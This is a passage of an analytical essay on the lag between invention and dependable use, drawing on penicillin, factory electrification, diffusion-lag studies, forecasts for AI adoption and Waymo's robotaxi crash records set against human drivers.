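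Suppose an aircraft with two such engines makes a 10-hour flight. The chance that one engine stops is about 20/50,000, or one in 2,500. The chance that the other stops during the three hours the aircraft then needs to reach an airport is 3/50,000. If the failures are independent, both engines stop on about one flight in 42 million. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could make the true risk much higher, so regulators also looked at how airlines maintained their aircraft. By this standard, jets took 48 to 51 years to become dependable enough for two-engined ocean flights.

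### Penicillin

In September 1928, Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He called the active substance penicillin and published the discovery the next year. It was difficult to extract and quickly lost its strength, and chemists who tried to purify it gave up. Fleming injected crude extract into healthy animals and found it harmless, but did not test whether it would cure infected ones.

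Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists several delays that seem normal, including the gap of more than a decade before penicillin became a drug. It argues that inventors have to become interested in a problem, find time and money for it and then work through failures. This is a fair account of the delay, but for most of that time, from the early 1930s to 1939, hardly anyone was trying to turn penicillin into a drug.

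Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford in 1939. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract penicillin without destroying it:

1. cool the liquid in which the mould has grown and make it acidic;
2. shake it with a solvent, which takes up the penicillin;
3. shake the solvent with slightly alkaline water, which takes the penicillin back and leaves many impurities behind.

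Freeze-drying then turned the penicillin solution into a stable powder. In May 1940 the group gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The powder was still mostly impurities, so a similar test with a crude extract might have worked in 1930, though a laboratory then would have had more trouble keeping the extract stable.

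Once the group began treating people, it struggled to make enough penicillin. Its first seriously ill patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941, then relapsed and died after the drug ran out. The mould grew only on the surface of a shallow liquid, so the group needed hundreds of small vessels to produce enough for a few patients.

In the summer of 1941, Florey and Heatley took their mould to the United States, where a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked with drug companies to raise the yield. The laboratory fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, and output rose at least tenfold. Companies learned to grow mould throughout deep tanks by stirring the liquid and pumping sterile air through it. One tank could then replace thousands of bottles. Fleming's strain did poorly in tanks, so researchers looked for other strains and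 in 1943 found a much better one on a mouldy melon. Other researchers exposed its spores to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the mutants that produced the most penicillin.

These gains multiplied one another, since a better strain raised the output of every tank already built. US production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The war brought funding for this work and led several companies to share results they might otherwise have kept secret. The mould's short growing time also helped. A batch takes days to grow, so researchers could find out within about a week whether a new strain or feed was better, whereas Apollo's engineers might have to wait more than a year to see corrosion break a connection.

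Penicillin was still not dependable once it was available, because a weak or contaminated batch could kill a patient. From 1945, US law required the Food and Drug Administration to test and certify batches before sale. Dependable use therefore came 17 years after discovery, and the active work took about eight of those years. By the end of the 1940s, however, bacteria that resisted penicillin were common in hospitals, which made the drug less reliable even though its quality had stayed constant.

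### Electric factories

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1885 Frank Sprague introduced what Devine calls the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower, and by late 1886, 250 of them were running in American cities. Devine gives no failure rates, but printers and textile mills were using motors widely by the early 1890s, which suggests that reliability was not the main obstacle for long.

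The economic benefits took much longer. The table gives Devine's figures for the share of machine-driving power that came from electric motors, and his indexes of output per hour of labour and per unit of capital (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric share of driving power | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
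| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!"

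In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts. A breakdown then stopped only one machine. More importantly, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes where the belts had been.

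Changing from shafts to electric group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but power usually made up no more than 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive also often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had adopted electric drive and wanted to talk about it, so the average gain was probably smaller, but it would still have been many times the saving on coal.

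David attributes the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Even new factories needed architects and engineers who knew how to plan around electric motors, and those people had to gain experience in many industries and places.

Factories wear out slowly, which can produce a lag like this even when the motor has no faults. If a factory lasts 40 years, factories are spread evenly over all ages, and every replacement from some date is electric, half of them will have changed after 20 years. The electric share rose from under 5% to 53% between 1899 and 1919. The close match is partly luck, because owners could convert a factory early and new industries could start with electricity, but the example shows how slowly even a well-proven technology can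 spread.

Technical problems added to the delay. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. Machine makers also had to redesign their tools to carry motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building motors into machines as only a trend. Before the First World War, most factories with motors had to generate their own electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of power from utilities fell substantially.

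David and Wright also credit electricity with only part of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which fits a cause that affected factories in general, but both cheaper power and more expensive labour would have done that.

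National figures are much better evidence of when productivity rose than of how much of the rise came from electric motors. Records from individual factories could help separate the causes, but the original US census returns for manufacturers no longer exist, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which instead uses reports on North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926.

Under the definitions used here, the 40 years between Edison's power stations and the productivity gains of the 1920s are a diffusion lag. They are good evidence of how long businesses take to reorganise around a new technology, but a forecaster who used all 40 years to estimate how long engineers take to make one dependable would get a figure several times too high.

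### Comparing the causes

The table compares the four cases with the transistor. The dates of dependable use are judgements. The boiler and the jet engine each have two dates because their users had different requirements.

| Technology | Invention | First use | Dependable use | Years from invention to dependable use | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | 1952 | 1957–59 | 10–12 | Controlling contamination and making units alike |
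| High-pressure boiler | about 1801 | by 1803 | 1850s on passenger steamboats; 1915 or later in factories | about 50; at least 114 | Learning why boilers failed, then enforcing standards |
| Jet engine | 1937 | 1944 | 1958 for long-distance airlines; 1985–88 for twin-engined ocean flights | 21; 48–51 | Heat-resistant metals, fatigue and stricter requirements |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1941 | 1945 | 17 | Lack of effort, then low yield |
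| Electric factory motor | before 1883 | 1883 | about 1890 | under 10 from first use | Reliability took little of the time; reorganising factories took until the 1920s |

More money and attention would have shortened some of these intervals much more than others. The Franklin Institute's experiments cost very little and did not obviously require 1830s technology. Someone could probably have done similar work 20 years earlier, and Congress could have required a pressure test in 1838. Penicillin progressed quickly once people worked on it. A better-funded jet programme could have bought better alloys, but engineers would still have had to run engines for thousands of hours to find out how they aged. Factory owners could have replaced their buildings sooner, at a loss.

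The inventions also differed in how much they depended on the systems around them. A doctor could inject penicillin without changing much else in the hospital. Jet engines exposed a weakness in the aircraft, and electric motors needed new machines, buildings and sources of power before they delivered most of their benefits. A long delay between invention and dependable use therefore does not necessarily mean that the invention itself was hard to improve.

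These five cases were chosen because their causes differ, so they can't show how common each cause is. Their average lag wouldn't mean much either, because the boiler would dominate it, and the boiler's lag could be counted as about 50 years or as 114. All five technologies also succeeded. Passenger airships never became dependable enough to keep their customers, so they would have no end date to put in the table. Military demand played a large part in the histories of the transistor, the jet engine and penicillin, so these cases may also make quick progress look more common than it is among inventions that no government urgently wants.

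## Average lags across many technologies and how far to trust them

Economists and energy researchers have measured lags for larger groups of technologies than the five just compared, and their averages range from about two decades to more than four. A date forecast by adding one of these averages to the year modern AI began would depend on which events the researchers timed, which technologies they included and which year counts as the beginning.

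### Four studies and their clocks

Gross and colleagues studied 13 technologies, including the car, the mobile phone and solar power. The median time from invention to widespread use, defined as 20% of peak use, was 32 years, ranging from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median time from invention to market was 18 years (range 5 to 37), and the median from market to widespread use was also 18 years (range 8 to 46). These two medians don't add up to 32 because a different technology can be in the middle of each list.

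The nine consumer and other end-use products had a median lag of 27 years, compared with 43 for the four ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues suggest that power stations spread slowly because they last for decades and take time to scale up. Policy can also affect the lag. A European restriction on burning gas for power was in force from 1975 to 1990, which was 15 of the 46 years that efficient combined-cycle gas turbines took to become widespread in Britain.

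*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covers 30 products launched in the United States. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) reports that these products took an average of 30 years to go from invention to first sale, and another 14 before sales took off. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists how long sales stayed low in 30 new markets, including two years for compact disc players and 37 for electric blankets. The mean is 14 years but the median is 10, because a few slow products pull up the mean.

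Bento and Wilson measured the "formative phase" of 16 energy technologies. This phase starts when a maker first sells a product in a continuing series instead of as a one-off, and ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted it. It lasted 22 years on average, with a range of 4 to 85. This measure leaves out the laboratory years and most of the later spread. When they used the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology, the mean rose to 75 years.

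*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data from 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their 2008 draft gave 47 years. With more technologies and fewer countries, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives 41. All these averages include many countries far from the place of invention, so they mostly measure how long a technology takes to reach other countries.

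Researchers in this line of work usually can't look up the year when a technology reached each country, so they infer it from how fast its use is growing. In the model that Fink and colleagues use, the logarithm of a country's output from a technology includes the term

β ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention, D is the delay before the technology arrived and β is a constant. This term makes output grow at a rate of β/(t − τ − D), which is high soon after arrival and falls later. If β is 1 and this growth is 10% a year, the technology arrived about 10 years ago. If it was invented 50 years ago, the lag is 40 years. An error in the assumed growth curve would put the arrival date wrong as well.

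| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 13 technologies | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use, usually in one leading country | 32 years (median) |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 US products | Invention | First sale | 30 years (mean) |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 US products | First sale | Sales take-off | 14 years (mean) |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First continuing series on sale | 2.5% of potential users | 22 years (mean) |
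| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies in 166 countries | Invention | Arrival in each country | 45 years (mean) |

### Problems with the samples

These averages mostly leave out failed technologies. Gross and colleagues chose commercial successes, partly because good data on them were available. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* describes Agarwal and Bayus's 30 products as ones that led to successful new markets. Bento and Wilson also used technologies that had reached a mass market, and they recommend studying failures next. The historian David Edgerton has similarly complained that histories of technology tend to follow the inventions that later became important.

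Leaving out failures makes success look more likely and quicker. Seven of Gross's 13 technologies became widespread within 32 years, so a forecaster might give a new technology a 54% chance of doing the same. But if one technology failed for each that succeeded, the chance would be 7 in 26, or 27%.

The choice of invention date also depends on hindsight. Gross and colleagues date wind power from 1957 and find a lag of 40 years. Bento and Wilson record the first wind turbine in 1887, which would make the lag 110 years. They list a 1957 turbine at Gedser, in Denmark, as the design that became dominant, but nobody could have known that in 1957. The personal computer is similarly hard to date. According to Bayus and colleagues, people had the idea in the 1950s, the technology made it possible in the 1960s, and the first commercial models appeared in 1974.

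Some of the technologies had not finished spreading. LED lights made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that LEDs had not reached widespread use, but their calculation still uses 24 years for LEDs, which must be too low. If LEDs become widespread by 2024, the median lag stays at 32 years, but if they take until 2031 or later, it rises to 39.

For products that are still spreading, Gross and colleagues substitute current use for the unknown peak, which makes the lag look shorter. For example, Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so the car reached the 20% mark in 1954, when they had 53 million. The same study done in 1954 would have put the mark at about 11 million vehicles, which the country must have passed much earlier.

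Thirteen cases also give only a rough median. If they were a random sample, each would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The chance that three or fewer would fall below it is about 5%, and the chance that three or fewer would fall above it is the same. We could therefore be about 90% confident that the true median lies between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest values, 27 and 44 years. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample wasn't random.

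Bento and Wilson's mean formative phase falls from 22 years to 18 without the eighteenth-century stationary steam engine, which took 85 years. The steam engine also accounts for most of the difference they found between technologies that needed new infrastructure or habits, with a mean of 31 years, and ready substitutes, with a mean of 17. It is one of six technologies in the slower group, and without it that group's mean is about 20 years.

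### Whether lags are getting shorter

If lags have been shrinking, an average over two centuries will overstate the lag for a new technology. Comin and Hobijn report that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

The average lag for recent technologies will look too short if a study includes only the countries each technology has reached, because the slow countries will be missing. A technology invented in 2005, for example, can't yet have taken 50 years to reach any country. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of earlier ones. This is evidence that lagging countries caught up faster, which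 could happen even if the first country took as long as ever to adopt a technology.

The dates from Bayus and colleagues allow a rough check. The 15 products that went on sale before 1946 averaged 19 years of low sales, the eight from 1946 to 1960 averaged 11, and the seven from after 1960 averaged 6. The last group has the same problem as Fink's recent technologies, since a product launched in 1983 could enter a study published in 2002 only if it took off within 19 years. Seven of the 15 oldest products took longer than that. But the products from 1946 to 1960 had at least 42 years to take off, longer than any product on the list needed, so their shorter average is better evidence of a real change. Still, there are only eight of them, and they differ from the earlier products in more than age.

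Other evidence that lags have shortened is weaker. Gross and colleagues say that the more recent products in their sample seem to have spread faster, but they want a larger sample before drawing that conclusion. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Three of their quickest cases, catalytic cracking of oil (4 years), jet aircraft (7) and nuclear power (13), benefited from unusual demand and funding around the Second World War. A forecaster may reasonably expect a consumer product to take off sooner now than in 1920, but these studies don't justify shortening the expected lag by a precise amount for every technology.

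### A forecast for AI

To apply these figures to AI, we first have to choose a year of invention. One candidate is 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images, showed how well such networks could work. Another is 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A third is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds Gross's medians to each of these years.

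| Starting event | Year | Market, after 18 years | Widespread use, after 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2030 | 2044 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2035 | 2049 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 2040 | 2054 |

The choice of start date moves the forecast by ten years. ChatGPT is the weakest choice because it was already a public product, whereas Gross and colleagues start from a laboratory test. The choice between AlexNet and the transformer depends on whether the forecast is about neural networks in general or only language models.

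The variation between technologies matters even more. The middle seven of Gross's 13 technologies took between 27 and 44 years, so counting from 2012 gives a forecast of 2039 to 2056. The full range of 20 to 69 years gives 2032 to 2081.

The forecasts in the first column have already proved wrong, because language models reached users much sooner than the median of 18 years. ChatGPT reached the public ten years after AlexNet and five after the transformer. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) puts the date earlier, in 2019, because it counts GPT-2, a previous OpenAI language model, as the first usable product. This speed was not unprecedented, since four of Gross's technologies also reached the market within ten years.

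### Updating the forecast as time passes

A forecaster who has already watched part of the interval should remove the past cases that no longer fit. If F(t) is the share of past technologies that had become widespread by year t, and a new one has not done so by year s, the chance that it will by year t is

[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

The table applies this to Gross's 13 technologies. The last column assumes that another 13 technologies failed but still looked alive throughout.

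| Years waited so far | Successes that took longer | Their median total lag | Median years still to wait | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| 14 | 13 | 32 | 18 | 50% |
| 25 | 10 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 43% |
| 40 | 4 | 50.5 | 10.5 | 24% |

No technology in the sample became widespread within 14 years, the time from AlexNet to 2026, so a forecaster would learn nothing about the total lag from waiting that long. A wait of 25 years would rule out the three fastest cases and move the expected date later. Failure also becomes more likely as the wait grows.

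A forecaster learns more when a technology reaches a milestone than when time passes without one. Once a product is on the market, the forecaster can replace the estimated time to market with the actual time and estimate only the second stage, from launch to widespread use. Adding that stage's median of 18 years to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2040 for widespread use. A quick launch brings that date forward only slightly. Among Gross's technologies, those that reached the market in 13 years or less had a median second stage of 15 years, compared with 18 for the others.

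AI has already spread faster than this forecast predicted, too. Esposito and Zhang cite surveys in which 33% of employed American adults used generative AI at work in mid-2024, and 45% by the second quarter of 2026. Even if every employed adult eventually uses it, 33% is more than 20% of that peak. By this measure, generative AI was in widespread use no more than 12 years after AlexNet and 7 after the transformer, faster than any of Gross's 13 technologies. Its users already had computers and phones, so it needed little new equipment in homes and offices.

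Counting users may exaggerate how far AI has spread, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. If we measured how much work AI does, the eventual peak could be many times today's level, and AI might still be far from 20% of that peak. But Gross and colleagues counted cars and phones in use, not how much people used them, so counting AI users is closer to their method.

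### What these clocks leave out

Like Gross and colleagues, the other researchers measured how long technologies took to reach sales and use, not how long they took to become reliable. A third of employed Americans might use a language model at work whether it was right 80% or 99.9% of the time, as long as they found it useful enough to justify checking its answers. So we can't directly estimate from the medians when AI will become dependable, and its rapid spread doesn't show that it already is.

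A technology can finish its formative phase long before it is dependable. Bento and Wilson date the formative phase of jet aircraft from 1952 to 1959, which includes the Comet crashes of 1954. American regulators did not begin to let twin-engined airliners fly up to two hours from an airport until about 26 years after that phase ended.

Sales may still give some indirect evidence of reliability. Agarwal and Bayus argue that sales start low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and take off after new firms enter and quality improves. If so, part of the 14 years before take-off was spent improving products. But quality also includes features and ease of use, and buyers respond to perceived as well as actual quality. We can't tell from the average how much of the 14 years was spent reducing failures.

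The definition of invention can also hide time spent on reliability. Roots of Progress describes early threshing machines that broke down too often and early light bulbs that burned out too quickly as prototypes and "not true inventions". On that definition, a device counts as invented only once it is reliable enough to be useful. Invention dates taken from histories written this way would produce very short reliability lags, because most of the work on reliability came before those dates.

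To build a base rate for reliability, researchers would need to find when each technology became dependable in use and include technologies that never did. They would also have to decide whose requirement for dependability counts. For steam boilers, that choice moves the date by about 60 years.

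## Self-driving cars from demonstration to driverless service

Self-driving cars have the longest record of any AI application between demonstration and public service. They provide unusually good evidence about reliability because US operators must report their crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

### From the first demonstrations to 14 cities

In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself most of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held races for vehicles with nobody inside. Five vehicles finished a desert course in 2005, and six finished a course through a mock town with traffic in 2007.

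Google started its own project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo. Karpathy told Patel that one of its cars drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014, and that he thought a product was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report by IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute. The service opened 25 years after the drive across the country, 13 years after the race through the mock town and 11 years after Google started its project.

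Waymo's main rival in 2023 was Cruise, which belonged to General Motors and had about 400 cars in San Francisco. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi service in December 2024. Uber, Apple and Argo had also abandoned their projects by then, so the 11 years from Google's start to public service is how long the most successful company took, not a typical company.

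Waymo has grown quickly since. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city add up to more than 3,600 cars (reprinted in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new service area in five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

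Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and China's Baidu also run robotaxis, but their reliability is much harder to judge. IIHS found that Waymo was the only US operator to publish its driverless mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the driverless operators that report to the US government. This method can show which types of crash are unusually common for driverless cars, but not how often the cars crash.

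### What filled the years

A car that handles ordinary traffic still has to handle rare events, such as a pedestrian thrown in front of it by another car. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, has said that Waymo's fleet meets events every week or month that a driver might meet once in a lifetime. The company's mileage supports this. Waymo equates 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they should have met a once-in-a-lifetime event about three times a week.

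Engineers can't wait for every such event to happen on the road, so they also use simulation, changing the speeds or positions in a recorded scene and checking how the software responds. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in this way. But a simulation only covers situations that somebody has recorded or thought of, and Waymo's head of research said in 2021 that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem.

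The car must also detect what is around it. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar so that one kind of sensor can still work when glare, darkness or rain impairs another. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. According to company figures quoted in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the system Waymo introduced in February 2026 has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, 42% fewer sensors than the previous version.

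Waymo makes the problem easier by choosing where to drive. Its cars stay inside service areas for which they carry detailed maps. The company started in Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain, and did not open in San Francisco until 2022. In each new city it first drives with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only its own employees, and then admits the public. This gradual expansion resembles the method Bishop and his colleagues proposed for building confidence in a new system.

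Remote workers help with some of the remaining difficulties. If a car can't determine which lane to take, for example, it can stop and request help from a worker, who may choose the lane or draw a path for it. Karpathy suspected that these workers do more than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. According to California's figures, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles.

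Companies also need permission from regulators. Waymo needed approval from California's utilities commission in August 2026 before it could expand into Sacramento and San Diego. Since 2014, California has also required firms that test self-driving cars to report their crashes, and the national regulator has required reports since 2021. Waymo has restricted its own service too. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed only at the end of July.

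### How many miles would prove it

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. The formula for a test without failures then gives

−ln(0.05)/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

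A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At its recent pace, Waymo would cover the distance in just over two years with its California driving alone. The required distance also depends on how safely people drive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles.

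Waymo had driven 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, but it has not passed this test, because the test allows no deaths and two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another Waymo, was then hit by a different car and died. Both deaths count because the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that the driver did not cause. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles. Waymo also changed its software and sensors many times over those 270 million miles, so the record combines the results of different versions of the system.

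Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.91 injury crashes per million miles on the roads where it operates. If a new self-driving car drove about 770,000 miles without an injury crash, that would show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate is lower than theirs.

### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published a series of such comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, the next paper, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covered 127 million. The journal has accepted it after peer review, according to Awan (2026). The researchers compared Waymo with people driving in the same places at the same times. This matters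 because Waymo drives a lot late at night in dense areas, and human drivers with the same schedule would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties.

| Source | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million, 2021–24 | Serious enough to report to the police | 68% lower |
| IIHS | about 50 million, 2021–24 | Any injury | 81% lower |
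| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82% lower (77 to 88%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any airbag opened | 86% lower (80 to 93%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Serious injury or death | 90% lower (78 to 100%) |
| Waymo's own update | 270 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo's own update | 270 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |

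The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

IIHS did its analysis independently, so its result for injuries is good evidence that Waymo has not simply chosen a flattering method. The IIHS results for all police-reportable crashes varied more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a typical driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes involving all companies' cars, so a different standard could have changed the result considerably. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistency in this standard may explain San Francisco's result.

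Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report, which are about a third of the total. Without that adjustment, the human rate in its figures to March 2026 would be about 2.66 per million miles instead of 3.91. Waymo's rate of 0.71 would still be 73% lower.

The results for the worst crashes are less certain. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 50. The difference is too large to be luck, but a few more such crashes would noticeably change the percentage. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold on rural roads or in snow. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be harder to beat. Crash counts also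 leave out other failures, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

Waymo's injury crash rate in its service areas is now known, and it is well below that of human drivers. No other company has shown this, so driverless cars are in a similar position to Apollo's logic gates in 1965, when only one supplier had met a demanding requirement. Driverless cars don't yet meet the full definition of dependable use.

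### Testing the march of nines

In October 2025 Karpathy attributed the long wait to the "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought the gap between demonstration and product was especially wide where failures have serious consequences. He didn't specify what counts as a failure, which we need to know to test his claim. The table shows how much the definition matters for Waymo's cars.

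| Event | Average distance between events | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote help (California, third quarter of 2026) | 200 miles | 2.3 |
| Any collision, however minor (California, third quarter of 2026) | 170,000 miles | 5.2 |
| Injury crash (five areas, to March 2026) | 1.4 million miles | 6.1 |
| Crash with serious injury or death (five areas, to March 2026) | about 74 million miles | 7.9 |

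Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years. At that pace, going from one nine to the six that Waymo has for injury crashes would take 8 to 13 years. Waymo took 11 years to open its public service, which only weakly confirms the estimate, because choosing a different row would have given a very different answer.

A better test is whether the failure rate kept falling after the service began. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues report in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that Waymo had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. By March 2026 it had driven about 31 times as far. Under Duane's rule with a slope of 0.5, the rate should have fallen to about 0.07, but it was 0.71. The earlier figure rests on only about three crashes, so the true rate then could have been anywhere from about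 0.1 to 1.2. Even if it was 1.2, the rate fell by much less than the factor of ten that counts as one nine.

One reason is that better software can't prevent most mistakes by other drivers. Of the roughly 157 injury crashes to March 2026, 73 were front-to-rear collisions. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, but are rear-ended only 40% less often. Waymo has done far better at junctions, where it had 13 injury crashes when human drivers would have had about 340. As the crashes Waymo can avoid become rarer, its crash rate depends more on other people.

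Another reason is that the driving became harder. Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers have injury crashes on the roads it uses rose from 2.80 to 3.91 per million miles, partly because its method changed but probably also because more of its driving was in places where people crash often. Its engineers may have used their improvements to expand the service at roughly constant risk instead of reducing the risk. If so, measuring only the failure rate, as the march of nines does, understates their progress.

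In the most recent figures from California, collisions of any severity fell from about 10.3 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third, a gain of about a quarter of a nine. The return to freeways, where cars have fewer chances for minor scrapes, may explain part of the drop. The rate of stops for remote help did not change.

### Where the case may mislead

A car can kill someone within a second of making a mistake, while a person can often check or undo a mistake in a document. A forecaster who applied the timetable for cars to all AI products would therefore predict too late a date for many of them. Karpathy objects that some software needs to be just as reliable, since one error could expose the personal data of millions of people. His point applies to software that holds such data, but not to a draft or a prototype.

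Strict regulation probably explains less of the delay than it seems to. Arizona was much more permissive than California, yet Waymo did not open to the public in Phoenix until 2020. Regulation had more influence on which cities came next and how quickly. Cost also slows the spread of robotaxis, because expanding a fleet requires more cars, whereas a company can run another copy of a language model on computers it already has. Karpathy agreed with Patel that purely digital products should therefore spread much faster.

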